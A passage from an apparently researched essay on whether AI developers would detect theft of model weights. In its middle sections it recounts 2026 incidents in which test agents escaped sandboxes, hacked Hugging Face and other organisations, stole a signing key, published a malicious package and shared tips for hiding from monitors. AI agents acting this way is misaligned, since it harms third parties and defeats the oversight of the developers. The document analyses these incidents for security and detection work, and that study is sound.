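Ding resigned on 26 December. About three days later, Google learned of his presentation in Beijing, though the indictment doesn't explain how. Google cut off his network access, searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. By then, 587 days had passed since the first upload. Security footage also showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

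Google's monitoring caught the December uploads within six days, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is partly right that the company "detected the exfiltration". But Ding had finished the larger theft seven months before that alert, and the alert alone did not lead Google to it. Google made the wider search after it learned of the investor pitch, a clue that a thief with no company to promote would not have given.

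The search succeeded because Google still had records of transfers from May 2022. If Google had kept only 90 days of logs, it would have lost the record of every upload in the first series.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, but he let the theft convictions stand. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

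The Justice Department had called the theft "a calculated breach of trust". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge considered it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If the judge was right, a disorganized thief evaded one of the world's best-equipped technology companies for 19 months. However, Ding's method of pasting material into notes suited documents and would not work for two terabytes of weights.

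### What governments tell developers

Intelligence about a thief helps a developer only if the agency holding it shares it. Public evidence shows that agencies warn AI developers about threats, but it contains little about specific intrusions.

The best-documented tip to an AI developer came in May 2024, when a "credible source" said its security team had seen a suspected China-based group sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes an attachment that would have let the group take screenshots and copy data from an infected computer. OpenAI found that its security systems had already blocked the emails to corporate accounts. It then examined the group's other equipment and found ChatGPT accounts that the group was using for its hacking work. OpenAI doesn't identify the source, which may not have been a government, but it credits the security company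 Proofpoint with an image of one of the emails.

In 2026, the US government began to talk more openly with developers, but mostly about distillation. In an April memorandum, the White House promised to share information about the methods and actors involved, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued the joint warning that named the six Chinese companies.

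A developer can notice distillation more easily than the use of a stolen copy, because each distillation request passes through its own servers or a partner's. An agency can also look for patterns across companies, which helps when attackers spread their requests over several providers to avoid "single-point detection", as the September warning described. Someone who runs stolen weights on his own machines sends the developer no requests, so an agency would need intelligence from inside the thief's organization to detect the theft.

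In December, the NSA warned of more than distillation. It said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies and that it was working with those companies, according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). Such a general warning can justify spending more on security, but it doesn't give investigators a specific lead to follow, as a suspicious network address or the name of a stolen file could.

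None of these statements describes an agency telling a developer that someone had copied its weights. Their silence on this is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the agency and the developer could both have reasons to keep such a notice secret. An agency might also say nothing about a theft it knew of in order to protect its source, as American officials did with the decrypted Soviet cables.

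Developers also have ways to warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has rules for sharing information about threats. Its *Progress Update* says these include attempts to gain unauthorized access to models. A government-backed center for sharing information about AI threats was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting what competitors shared about distillation.

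Under these arrangements, a developer that finds an intruder can share the network addresses the intruder used, and the others can search their own logs for them. This can reveal other intrusions, but only if one developer finds the intruder first.

### Duties to report

Legislators have tried to ensure that authorities hear about serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both date from 2025, but they treat the theft of weights differently.

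| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to report | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter |
| Is theft of weights enough? | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 5 days after becoming aware |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office |

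Because of the injury condition, if a state copied a model and used it only for research, a developer that discovered the theft would not have to report it under SB 53's provision on stolen weights. Under the European code, the theft alone would be enough to trigger a report. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

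SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But under both systems, the deadline is counted only from when the developer learns of the incident. If thieves copied 100 models and developers noticed ten of the thefts, perfect compliance with the European code would produce ten reports. Stricter deadlines or higher fines could make those reports faster and more complete but would not by themselves reveal the other 90 thefts.

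A reporting duty could discourage a developer from looking for thefts, because each theft the developer discovers brings paperwork and possibly bad publicity. The European code partly addresses this by asking developers to look for incidents in outside sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers. That would help with a leak like Miqu, which people were discussing online, but there would be no such discussion if a thief kept the weights private.

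## How soon have AI developers noticed their own incidents?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that AI models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. These incidents were not thefts of model weights, but the dates both companies published show how long an AI developer can take to notice unauthorized activity in its own systems, and what can go wrong after someone notices.

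The models were working as agents, meaning they ran commands and used software by themselves to complete a task. Most of the incidents happened during tests of how well the models could hack. The developers had turned off some of the usual safeguards for these tests, which should have run without internet access.

### Three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet by 26 May 2026. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that an internal team noticed at around that time. The team also saw an agent using an internal software server as a message board, where agents had been leaving each other notes for two weeks.

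On 26 June, agents took administrator-level control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym. They recognized that agents were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' activity crashed the server late on 4 July. Responders investigated after another alert on 5 July, and this time they found the administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by early on 6 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again early the next day.

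From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, looking for material that would help them pass the tests. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged suspicious internal activity on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next | Distance from the first break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
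| About 26 May | Forbidden internet access and the message board | The activity continued | 46 days before |
| 27 June | Agents moving through the network | Staff let the test continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Administrator-level control of the server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing | 6 days before |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the test within six hours | 8 days after |

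OpenAI took 55 days from the first sighting to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Until early July, its main failure was in escalation, because staff saw what the agents were doing but did not stop it. From 8 July it also failed to detect the agents, which had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days when the alert went off on 19 July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, likewise concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

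Better alarms fix only one of these failures. If monitoring notices 80% of thefts and staff escalate 25% of those, the developer responds to 20% of thefts. Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 25%, while doubling the escalation rate would raise it to 40%. These numbers are invented, but in OpenAI's case three warnings did not prevent the attack.

### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

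The alert on 19 July went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. The alert did not detect the attack on Hugging Face, and it might never have gone off if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the incident first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to earlier that week, so the company took no more than about five days to notice. A system that uses language models to sort security alerts had connected several signals. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were.

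OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face credentials it had found in its internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. This was how OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

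OpenAI responded much faster to the last alert than to the earlier ones, but perhaps not fast enough to prevent a theft of weights. The alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Copying a 2-terabyte model at one gigabit per second would have taken 4.4 hours.

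Agents copied at least one valuable secret out of OpenAI's systems. On 13 July they took a signing key that let them create administrator credentials for the software server, and OpenAI found out only after the alert six days later. The key, like the one stolen from Microsoft, was far too small to stand out in outgoing traffic.

OpenAI also had trouble accounting for every version of the model that was mainly responsible, and it is hard for a developer to protect copies of its weights that it has lost track of. By 23 July, staff had locked away the weights and reported that the whole model family was shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found another saved version still running with little traffic.

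Most of these dates come from OpenAI. The company invited researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but limited their review to roughly the week of the breach (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The researchers therefore couldn't check OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June.

### Incidents that a developer knew about

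A company that discloses an incident late may have detected it earlier. Agents apparently run by OpenAI used a German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Nolan writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. Outside researchers found that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that someone at the company had noticed and stepped in. But OpenAI did not say when it learned of the activity, so we don't know how long detection took.

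OpenAI kept an earlier breach private for longer. In early 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The company told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from The New York Times. The newspaper reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. For about 15 months, OpenAI knew about the breach, but an outsider counting known breaches at AI developers would have missed it.

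### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests for similar incidents. By 24 July it had found three among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three took place in test environments run by a partner company, Irregular. A configuration error had left the internet accessible, and Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

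The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took roughly three to four months to notice them. That is close to the 122-day median for espionage in Mandiant's data, although Anthropic later found that Claude had never tried to conceal what it did.

When Anthropic announced the incidents on 30 July, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and they had not detected the activity either. In the most serious case, Claude had obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it had published a malicious program on PyPI, a public software registry. PyPI's security systems removed the program after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. The removal did not alert Anthropic.

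Anthropic had generally reviewed its tests by running automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If a developer checks a random 1% of its runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those six is

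1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

Checking 10% would raise the chance to 47%. And the reviewer must still recognize the problem.

The July search was also incomplete, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed some of them. Anthropic found these in August, while gathering material for an independent review by METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. It had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

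Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but an AI reviewer can overlook a serious case. Anthropic also tested a new set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the PyPI incident because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated.

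Anthropic could find all four incidents because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 90 days, as many organizations do with their logs, the January transcripts would have been gone by the beginning of May, and its July search would have found nothing from before 25 April.

Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could also correct its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The new explanation gave Anthropic more reason to change how it trained its models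 than the first, which pointed mainly to network settings and monitoring.

Monitoring a test while it runs can reveal problems sooner. The UK government's AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI and Anthropic models on 25 July. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers and discovered that some agents had gone beyond their limits. It contained them within about an hour, OpenAI (2026) reports. The institute noticed the problem within three days, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. When outsiders run a developer's models, the developer may depend on them to notice problems and report them.

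### Human intruders

Two other incidents in 2026 were break-ins. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to selected organizations. A worker at one of its contractors gained access anyway and shared it with a small group, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relies on a Bloomberg report. The group reportedly stuck to simple tasks such as making websites so that Anthropic would not notice.

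Tom's Hardware gives no dates for the access or its detection, so its report doesn't show how long detection took. The people using the model wanted to avoid notice, so they chose requests that would look ordinary. A thief with a copy of the weights would not need this precaution.

Fireworks, which runs AI models for other businesses, may have discovered an intrusion more quickly. It found one breach on 6 October 2026, but *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) doesn't give the date that breach began. In a second incident, criminals attacked a cloud provider on 23 October and reached Fireworks' development machines the next day. Fireworks announced this on 9 November, so it took at most 16 days to find out, and may have taken only a day or two, since companies usually investigate before announcing a breach.

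The kind of attacker may explain much of that speed. Fireworks attributes the first breach to a financially motivated group and considers both breaches part of a wider series of attacks in which criminals take over companies' access to AI models. Google and Mandiant have seen such attacks run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, which a victim will probably notice.

### Test agents and weight thieves

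OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were in some ways easier to notice than a thief would be. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server until it crashed, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the attack. Both developers could also read what the agents had written while they worked, a record that a human intruder doesn't leave. Agents on the German wiki did share tips for hiding from human monitors, but a careful spy would probably attract less attention, so a theft of weights may take longer to detect than these incidents did.

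These delays may also overstate how long a theft of weights would go unnoticed, because developers have more reason to watch the systems that hold their weights than the systems they use for tests. Anthropic ran its tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so its delay of several months is little evidence of how well it monitors its weights. OpenAI had monitored its agents' reasoning mainly when its staff used them for coding, not during research like this. Its agents did gain administrator access to part of its research infrastructure, but OpenAI does not report that they took any weights.

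The problems with escalation are more likely to apply to weight theft. OpenAI's responders had a plausible explanation for the hacking they saw in the June alert, because a hacking test was running. At the start of the Aurora investigation, Google's intern similarly assumed that an intruder was another intern. The engineers who work with model weights every day would supply equally plausible explanations for an unusual transfer.

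### What the developers changed

Both developers changed their defenses substantially after they learned of the incidents. Anthropic paused its partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It now monitors tests in real time with a new program. If an agent tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the agents throughout.

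Anthropic began a large security effort in April, before it knew of any of these incidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But this work overlooked tests, especially those run by partners, a gap that the incidents later revealed.

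OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July. In August, it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and tightened network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Besides the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest risk level for hacking ability. It's hard to know how much OpenAI would have changed for either reason alone.

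OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning during training and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning exactly what the monitors needed to find. In September, it disclosed six more incidents and began to introduce a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

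An incident on 20 September tested these changes. A model reached an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In July, by contrast, agents had been on the internet for more than eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them. The change is large, but two incidents are too few to measure the improvement.

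OpenAI then paused training again, this time for all its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November, the company was running its most advanced training without live internet access and had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The central system addresses the shutdown that failed in September, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when the staff on call saw no need to stop the test.

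## What does a record without detected thefts show?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights from the developer's own systems. Among the known cases, Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu got out through people to whom the developers had given the weights, and Linwei Ding took documents rather than weights from Google. How reassuring this record is depends on whether developers would have noticed a theft and told anyone about it.

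### What developers and officials have disclosed

Anthropic had a legal reason to be candid when it filed for its stock market listing in October 2026, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious loss. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic described model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and said that outsiders had tried to copy, distill or reverse-engineer its models. Zhou mentions no successful theft of weights, but Anthropic could disclose only thefts it knew about.

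The copying that developers and governments report is mostly distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes illicit distillation among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The six Chinese companies US agencies accused in September had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Developers can notice distillation more easily than weight theft, so it would dominate the public record even if both were equally common.

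Recent reports on developers' security give some reason to doubt that the record is complete. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times article from 4 December, in which two unnamed people said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. That level is meant to stop criminals but not states. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

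Anthropic's own statements are stronger evidence than the unnamed sources. In an August risk report, it described states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, along with sophisticated insiders, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no leading developer could yet protect its models against them. The press coverage still treats theft by a state as a possibility, and neither the ratings nor Anthropic's admission is evidence that it has happened. The ratings also measure how well a developer can stop a thief, which is related to but different from how likely it is to notice one.

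A developer that noticed a theft might keep it secret, as OpenAI did for about 15 months with the 2023 breach of its messaging system. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack showed a need for better rules on sharing information about such incidents. The public may have heard of no theft because none happened, because nobody noticed one, or because a developer kept one secret.

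### What silence is worth

A developer that detected no theft in some period needs two numbers to calculate how much that should reassure it. The first is p, the probability it would have given to a theft in that period before knowing whether one had been detected. The second is the detection probability d, the chance that it would detect a theft if one happened.

If 1,000 developers each have a 20% chance of having their weights stolen this year, about 200 will be victims. If d, the probability that a victim detects the theft, is 0.9, about 180 of them will notice and 20 will not. Assuming no false alarms, the other 800 developers will also detect nothing. So about 820 developers will detect no theft, and about 20 of them, or 2.4%, will have had their weights stolen.

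If d is 0.1, 20 victims notice the theft and 180 do not. Of the 980 developers that have a silent year, 180, or 18.4%, have had their weights stolen. These developers began with a 20% chance of theft, so a silent year should barely lower their estimate.

The general formula, an application of Bayes' theorem, is

P(theft given silence) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The top is the probability that a theft happened and the developer missed it. The bottom is the probability of silence for any reason. The table shows the result for other starting probabilities:

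| Probability of theft before the silence | After silence, d = 0.9 | After silence, d = 0.5 | After silence, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11.1% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33.3% | 47.4% |

Nobody knows the right value of p, the prior probability of theft, for any AI developer, and people who start with different values will still disagree after a year without a detected theft. But such a year is never a reason to think a theft more likely. If the chance of detecting a theft, d, is zero, the probability stays at p, and if d is higher, the probability falls.

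A single value of d also hides differences between thieves. Suppose the 20% chance of theft consists of a 15% chance of theft by criminals, which the developer would notice 90% of the time, and a 5% chance of theft by a state, which it would notice 10% of the time. After a year with no detected theft, the chance that criminals have the weights falls from 15% to 1.7%. The chance that a state has them rises slightly, from 5% to 5.2%, because theft by criminals is now much less likely. The overall chance of theft still falls, from 20% to 7%, but the state's share of it rises from one quarter to three quarters.

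A year with no known theft is weaker evidence that no theft occurred for an outsider than for the developer, because the public learns of a theft only if the developer both notices and discloses it. If a developer notices 90% of thefts but would disclose only half of those, an outsider would learn of 45%. If both initially put the probability of a theft during the year at 20%, learning of none lowers the developer's estimate to 2.4% but the outsider's only to 12.1%.

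### Ten silent years

A longer record without detected thefts is stronger evidence, but how much stronger again depends on d, the probability that a theft is detected. Suppose two developers have each gone ten years without a detected theft, and the yearly probability of a successful theft, r, is 50% for the first and 5% for the second. For each developer, the chance of one year without a detected theft is 1 − rd, and the chance of ten such years in a row is (1 − rd)¹⁰.

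| | d = 0.9 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ten silent years if the yearly theft rate is 50% | 0.25% | 60% |
| Chance of ten silent years if the yearly theft rate is 5% | 63% | 95% |
| Ratio in favor of the lower rate | About 250 to 1 | About 1.6 to 1 |

With good detection (d = 0.9), ten years without a detected theft almost rule out the higher rate of one theft every two years on average. With poor detection (d = 0.1), a developer suffering thefts at that rate still has a 60% chance of detecting none in ten years. In such a decade, thieves would have copied its weights between four and five times on average. It would take about 119 years without a detected theft at d = 0.1 to favor the lower rate as strongly as ten years do at d = 0.9.

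AI developers don't have ten relevant years to look back on, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Four years without a detected theft favor the lower rate by only 9 to 1 at d = 0.9 and 1.2 to 1 at d = 0.1.

These ratios depend on the assumptions that there is at most one theft a year, that the developer notices it within the year or never, and that each year is independent of the others. Independence is the most doubtful. If a developer misses a thief one year because nobody monitors a certain connection, it will probably also miss the next thief who uses that connection.

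Suppose the developer doesn't know whether its d is 0.9 or 0.1 and considers the two equally likely. If d stays the same throughout, the developer should average the chances of silence under the two values before taking the ratio, which gives about 2.6 to 1 over ten years. Using the average d of 0.5 instead would give about 14 to 1. That figure makes the record look far more reassuring than it is, because it leaves out the possibility that the alarms have been poor all along.

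More years without a detected theft can't show which value of d is right, because the chance of such a record depends only on the product of r and d. A 50% theft rate with d = 0.1 gives a 5% chance of a detected theft each year, and so does a 5.6% theft rate with d = 0.9. The two records would look the same, even though the first developer suffers about nine times as many thefts. The developer therefore has to measure d in some other way.

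### Measuring detection with staged thefts

The most direct way to test whether a developer would detect a theft is to stage one. In staged exfiltration, a trusted team tries to move the weights, or a harmless file of the same size, out of the developer's network without warning the staff who monitor it. The developer knows how many attempts took place, which it can never know about real thefts. RAND's recommendations for its fourth security level include such attempts.

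Suppose that the team makes 20 attempts and the monitoring staff catch all of them. The best estimate of d is then 100%, but a developer with a somewhat lower d could have been lucky. The usual way to allow for luck is to find the value of d at which 20 catches in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

d²⁰ = 0.05, so d ≈ 0.86

The developer can then say with 95% confidence that d is at least 86%. If p is 20%, a year without a detected theft lowers the probability of theft to 3.4% or less. If staff had missed one of the 20 attempts, the lower bound on d would be about 78%. Showing that d is at least 99% would take 299 attempts without a miss.

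A few tests can be more informative than years without a detected theft. If five test thefts are all caught, the lower bound on d is about 0.55, which makes a d of 0.1 very implausible. A decade without a detected theft could not show that, because there may have been no thefts to detect.

The developer has to decide in advance what counts as catching a staged theft. It should count an attempt as missed if staff let it continue after an alarm, as OpenAI's staff did with their agents' activity on 27 June, or if the alarm went off only after the last file had left.

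The 86% applies only to thefts that resemble the staged ones. Testers usually draw on known techniques and have to avoid damaging systems that customers use. A real thief may have an accomplice on the staff or know of a software flaw that nobody else does, and can look for a route that the testers never tried. If all 20 attempts went through the main internet connection, they didn't test whether the company would detect someone carrying out a disk drive. If the team splits the attempts evenly among four routes, each gets only five, and the lower bound for each route alone is 55%. Since a thief will prefer the least monitored route, the weakest result is more relevant than the average.

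Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' trials show how much detection can depend on the thief's method. On one model, their alarm caught every attacker who hid weights in the answers without seeing the model's random numbers, but none who could see those numbers. A developer that had staged only the first kind of attack on that model would have estimated d at close to 100%, although d was close to zero for the second kind.

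A published test of a working network had a worse result. In 2022, a CISA team broke into the network of a large critical infrastructure organization at the organization's request. CISA considered the organization's defenses mature, but the staff never detected the team, even when it tried to provoke a response. A second login check kept the team out of one sensitive system, so the organization was better at blocking intruders than at noticing them. One exercise can't show how an AI developer would perform, but this one shows that an organization with mature defenses can have a very low d.

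### Claims that no observation can refute

No number of staged thefts could cover every method. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a similar limit applies throughout computer security. A single successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a successful attack may still come. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't prove the password safe, and it doesn't refute someone who insists that a thief will eventually guess it, because that prediction has no deadline.

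Herley concludes that security measures are easier to add than to remove. One successful attack shows that a system's existing measures are not enough, which can justify adding more. But showing that a measure is unnecessary would require establishing that a system is secure without it, which no observation can do.

Comparing organizations that use a security measure with those that don't is also of limited use when attacks are rare. As Herley points out, passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers may have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a defense helps. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so comparing their theft records would be even less informative.

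Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, agrees with most of this but thinks Herley goes too far, since people can still estimate and compare the cost-effectiveness of different measures. In the comments, Herley accepted the point but added that progress is hard if "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" always outweighs a lack of visible benefit. Another reader answered the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence with "It is if you've looked." In the formula for silence, looking carefully likewise means a high d, so silence greatly reduces the probability of theft, though never to zero.

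Herley's argument depends on the assumption that people recognize a bad outcome when it occurs. He notes that otherwise no claim about outcomes could be refuted. The assumption holds for most attacks but may fail for stolen weights. A customer whose bank account is empty knows that the password failed, but a developer may not know that its weights are on a foreign server and can go on believing that its defenses are sufficient.

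The same reasoning counts against anyone who claims that a theft happened without the developer noticing. Evidence could confirm this claim, as WikiLeaks' announcement did for the CIA, but it is very hard to refute. Neither a year without a detected theft nor a search of the logs that finds nothing can refute it, because a skilled enough thief might have left no trace. But the possibility of an unnoticed theft is not evidence that one happened, and a developer that accepted the claim because it couldn't be refuted could justify any security measure at any cost.

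Herley's remedy is to state the conditions and the time interval, so that everyone can agree beforehand on what would prove the claim wrong. For example, a developer's security team could examine this version:

*Between 1 January and 30 June 2026, someone sent at least 100 gigabytes of our model's weights out of this computing cluster through its metered connection.*

If the team kept complete records of outgoing traffic and can account for all but 10 gigabytes of it, the claim is false. This conclusion holds only if an intruder could not have altered the records and the team checked the legitimate traffic well enough to rule out weights hidden inside it. If the team deleted the records after 90 days, it can no longer test the claim for most of the period. The test also covers only theft over the network. Theft using a disk drive would need a separate claim and separate records, such as logs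 of who entered the server room.

The team could also replace the claim about a theft with one about detection, such as "our monitoring would miss at least half of all attempts to copy the weights by this method." If that were true, staff would catch all of five staged attempts at most about 3% of the time, so five catches would be good evidence against it. This claim is easier to test because the developer can stage the attempts itself instead of waiting for a real one.

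People outside the developer can't run such tests, but they can commit to a prediction with a deadline. Someone who thinks undetected thefts are common might predict that at least one theft from before 2027 will become public by 2035. If none did, that would count against their view, but only to the extent that such thefts tend to become public within a decade. Some secrets last much longer, such as George Koval's spying on the atomic bomb project.

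## Can security improve when losses are never observed?

A developer has to set a security budget this year, so it can't wait until 2035 to find out whether someone has copied its weights. If developers can improve security only by reacting to attacks, an undetected theft gives them no chance to improve. Two mathematical models show why reacting is often a good policy, but both assume that the defender sees the attacks.

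### Learning from each attack

Security experts usually recommend fixing weaknesses before an attacker uses them. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, proved that a defender who only reacts can do almost as well. They represent an organization's systems as a set of points connected by routes. One point might be a web server, with a route leading from it to the database behind it. Some points are valuable to an attacker, and the more the defender spends on a route, the more it costs an attacker to use it. Each round has four steps:

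1. The defender divides a fixed budget among the routes.
2. The attacker, who knows how the defender divided the budget, chooses a path.
3. The defender learns which routes the attacker used and how hard they are to defend.
4. The attacker pays the cost of the path and collects the value of the points along it.

The defender starts out knowing neither the routes nor what the attacker wants. After each attack, it shifts some of its budget toward the routes that the attacker used. Barth and colleagues compare the attacker's profit with what it would have been against the best fixed defense, which the defender could choose only with complete knowledge of the system. If B is the budget, n the number of routes and T the number of rounds, and all routes are equally easy to defend, the attacker's extra profit per round is at most

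B × [√(ln n / 2T) + (ln n + 1) / T]

With 100 routes, this limit is 21% of the budget after 100 rounds and 1.6% after 10,000.

Reacting can even work better than planning if the planner doesn't know what the attacker wants. If ten routes lead to ten different targets and the attacker wants only one, a planner who doesn't know which one spends a tenth of the budget on each route. A defender who reacts sees the attacker return to the same route and moves the budget there.

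The result holds only if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can move its budget freely. Barth and colleagues consider reactive defense unsuitable for catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round" in which to apply the lesson. A developer whose weights have been stolen could still protect its next model, but not the one already copied. A developer can reassign engineers quickly, but may need years to build an isolated network for its weights.

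The defender must also see what the attacker did, and this condition matters most for undetected theft. The reactive strategy spends nothing on a route until the defender has seen an attack on it. Suppose that criminals use one route and the defender sees all their attacks, while spies use another and it sees none of theirs. The defender will put its whole budget on the criminals' route and leave the spies' route open, however long the game lasts and however many criminal attacks it sees. A defender who split the budget evenly and never learned anything would be better protected against the spies.

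### Waiting to find the weakest link

Some organizations that put off buying defenses may be acting rationally. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender with an asset worth $1 million and 25 possible threats to it. The defender knows what each defense costs but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost an attacker. The attacker knows these attack costs exactly and uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it would be profitable. The defender loses $25,000 in each attack.

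The table compares a defender that must choose all its defenses at the start with one that can add more after seeing attacks.

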